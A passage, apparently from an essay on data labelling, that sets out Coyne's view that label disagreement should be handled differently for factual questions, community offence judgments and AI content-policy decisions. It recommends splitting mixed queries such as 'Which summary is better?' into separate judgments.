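| Is this claim true? | Give evidence about a fact | At least one person is wrong | Expert labellers, Dawid–Skene, majority vote |
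| Would people here find this offensive? | Give evidence about a community | Opinions differ, and the split is part of the answer | A representative sample, predicted distributions |
| Should the system be allowed to say this? | Decide for the public | People want different rules | A representative sample and a fair voting rule |

For the first two questions, there is a strong case for better instructions and checks, and a low agreement rate is a warning sign. For the last two, Coyne thinks agreement rates should not be used to test quality. Removing people because they disagree with the majority would make the sample less representative, and no later correction could restore their views.

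Keeping every label doesn't make a small group of contractors representative. Coyne argues that labellers can speak for the public only if the project chooses them at random or as a representative sample, and probably only if the developers agree to be bound by the result. A majority vote may then be fair even to those who lose, especially if they have a chance of winning on other questions. This justification differs from the 93% accuracy of three independent labellers, which matters only if there is a right answer.

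Many queries mix these roles. Labellers asked "Which summary is better?" may disagree about accuracy, where one of them may be wrong, or about length, where both may be right. Coyne recommends splitting such a query into separate judgments and treating each according to its purpose. A project could then take a majority vote on accuracy and keep the full range of opinions on length, though labellers would have to answer two questions instead of one.
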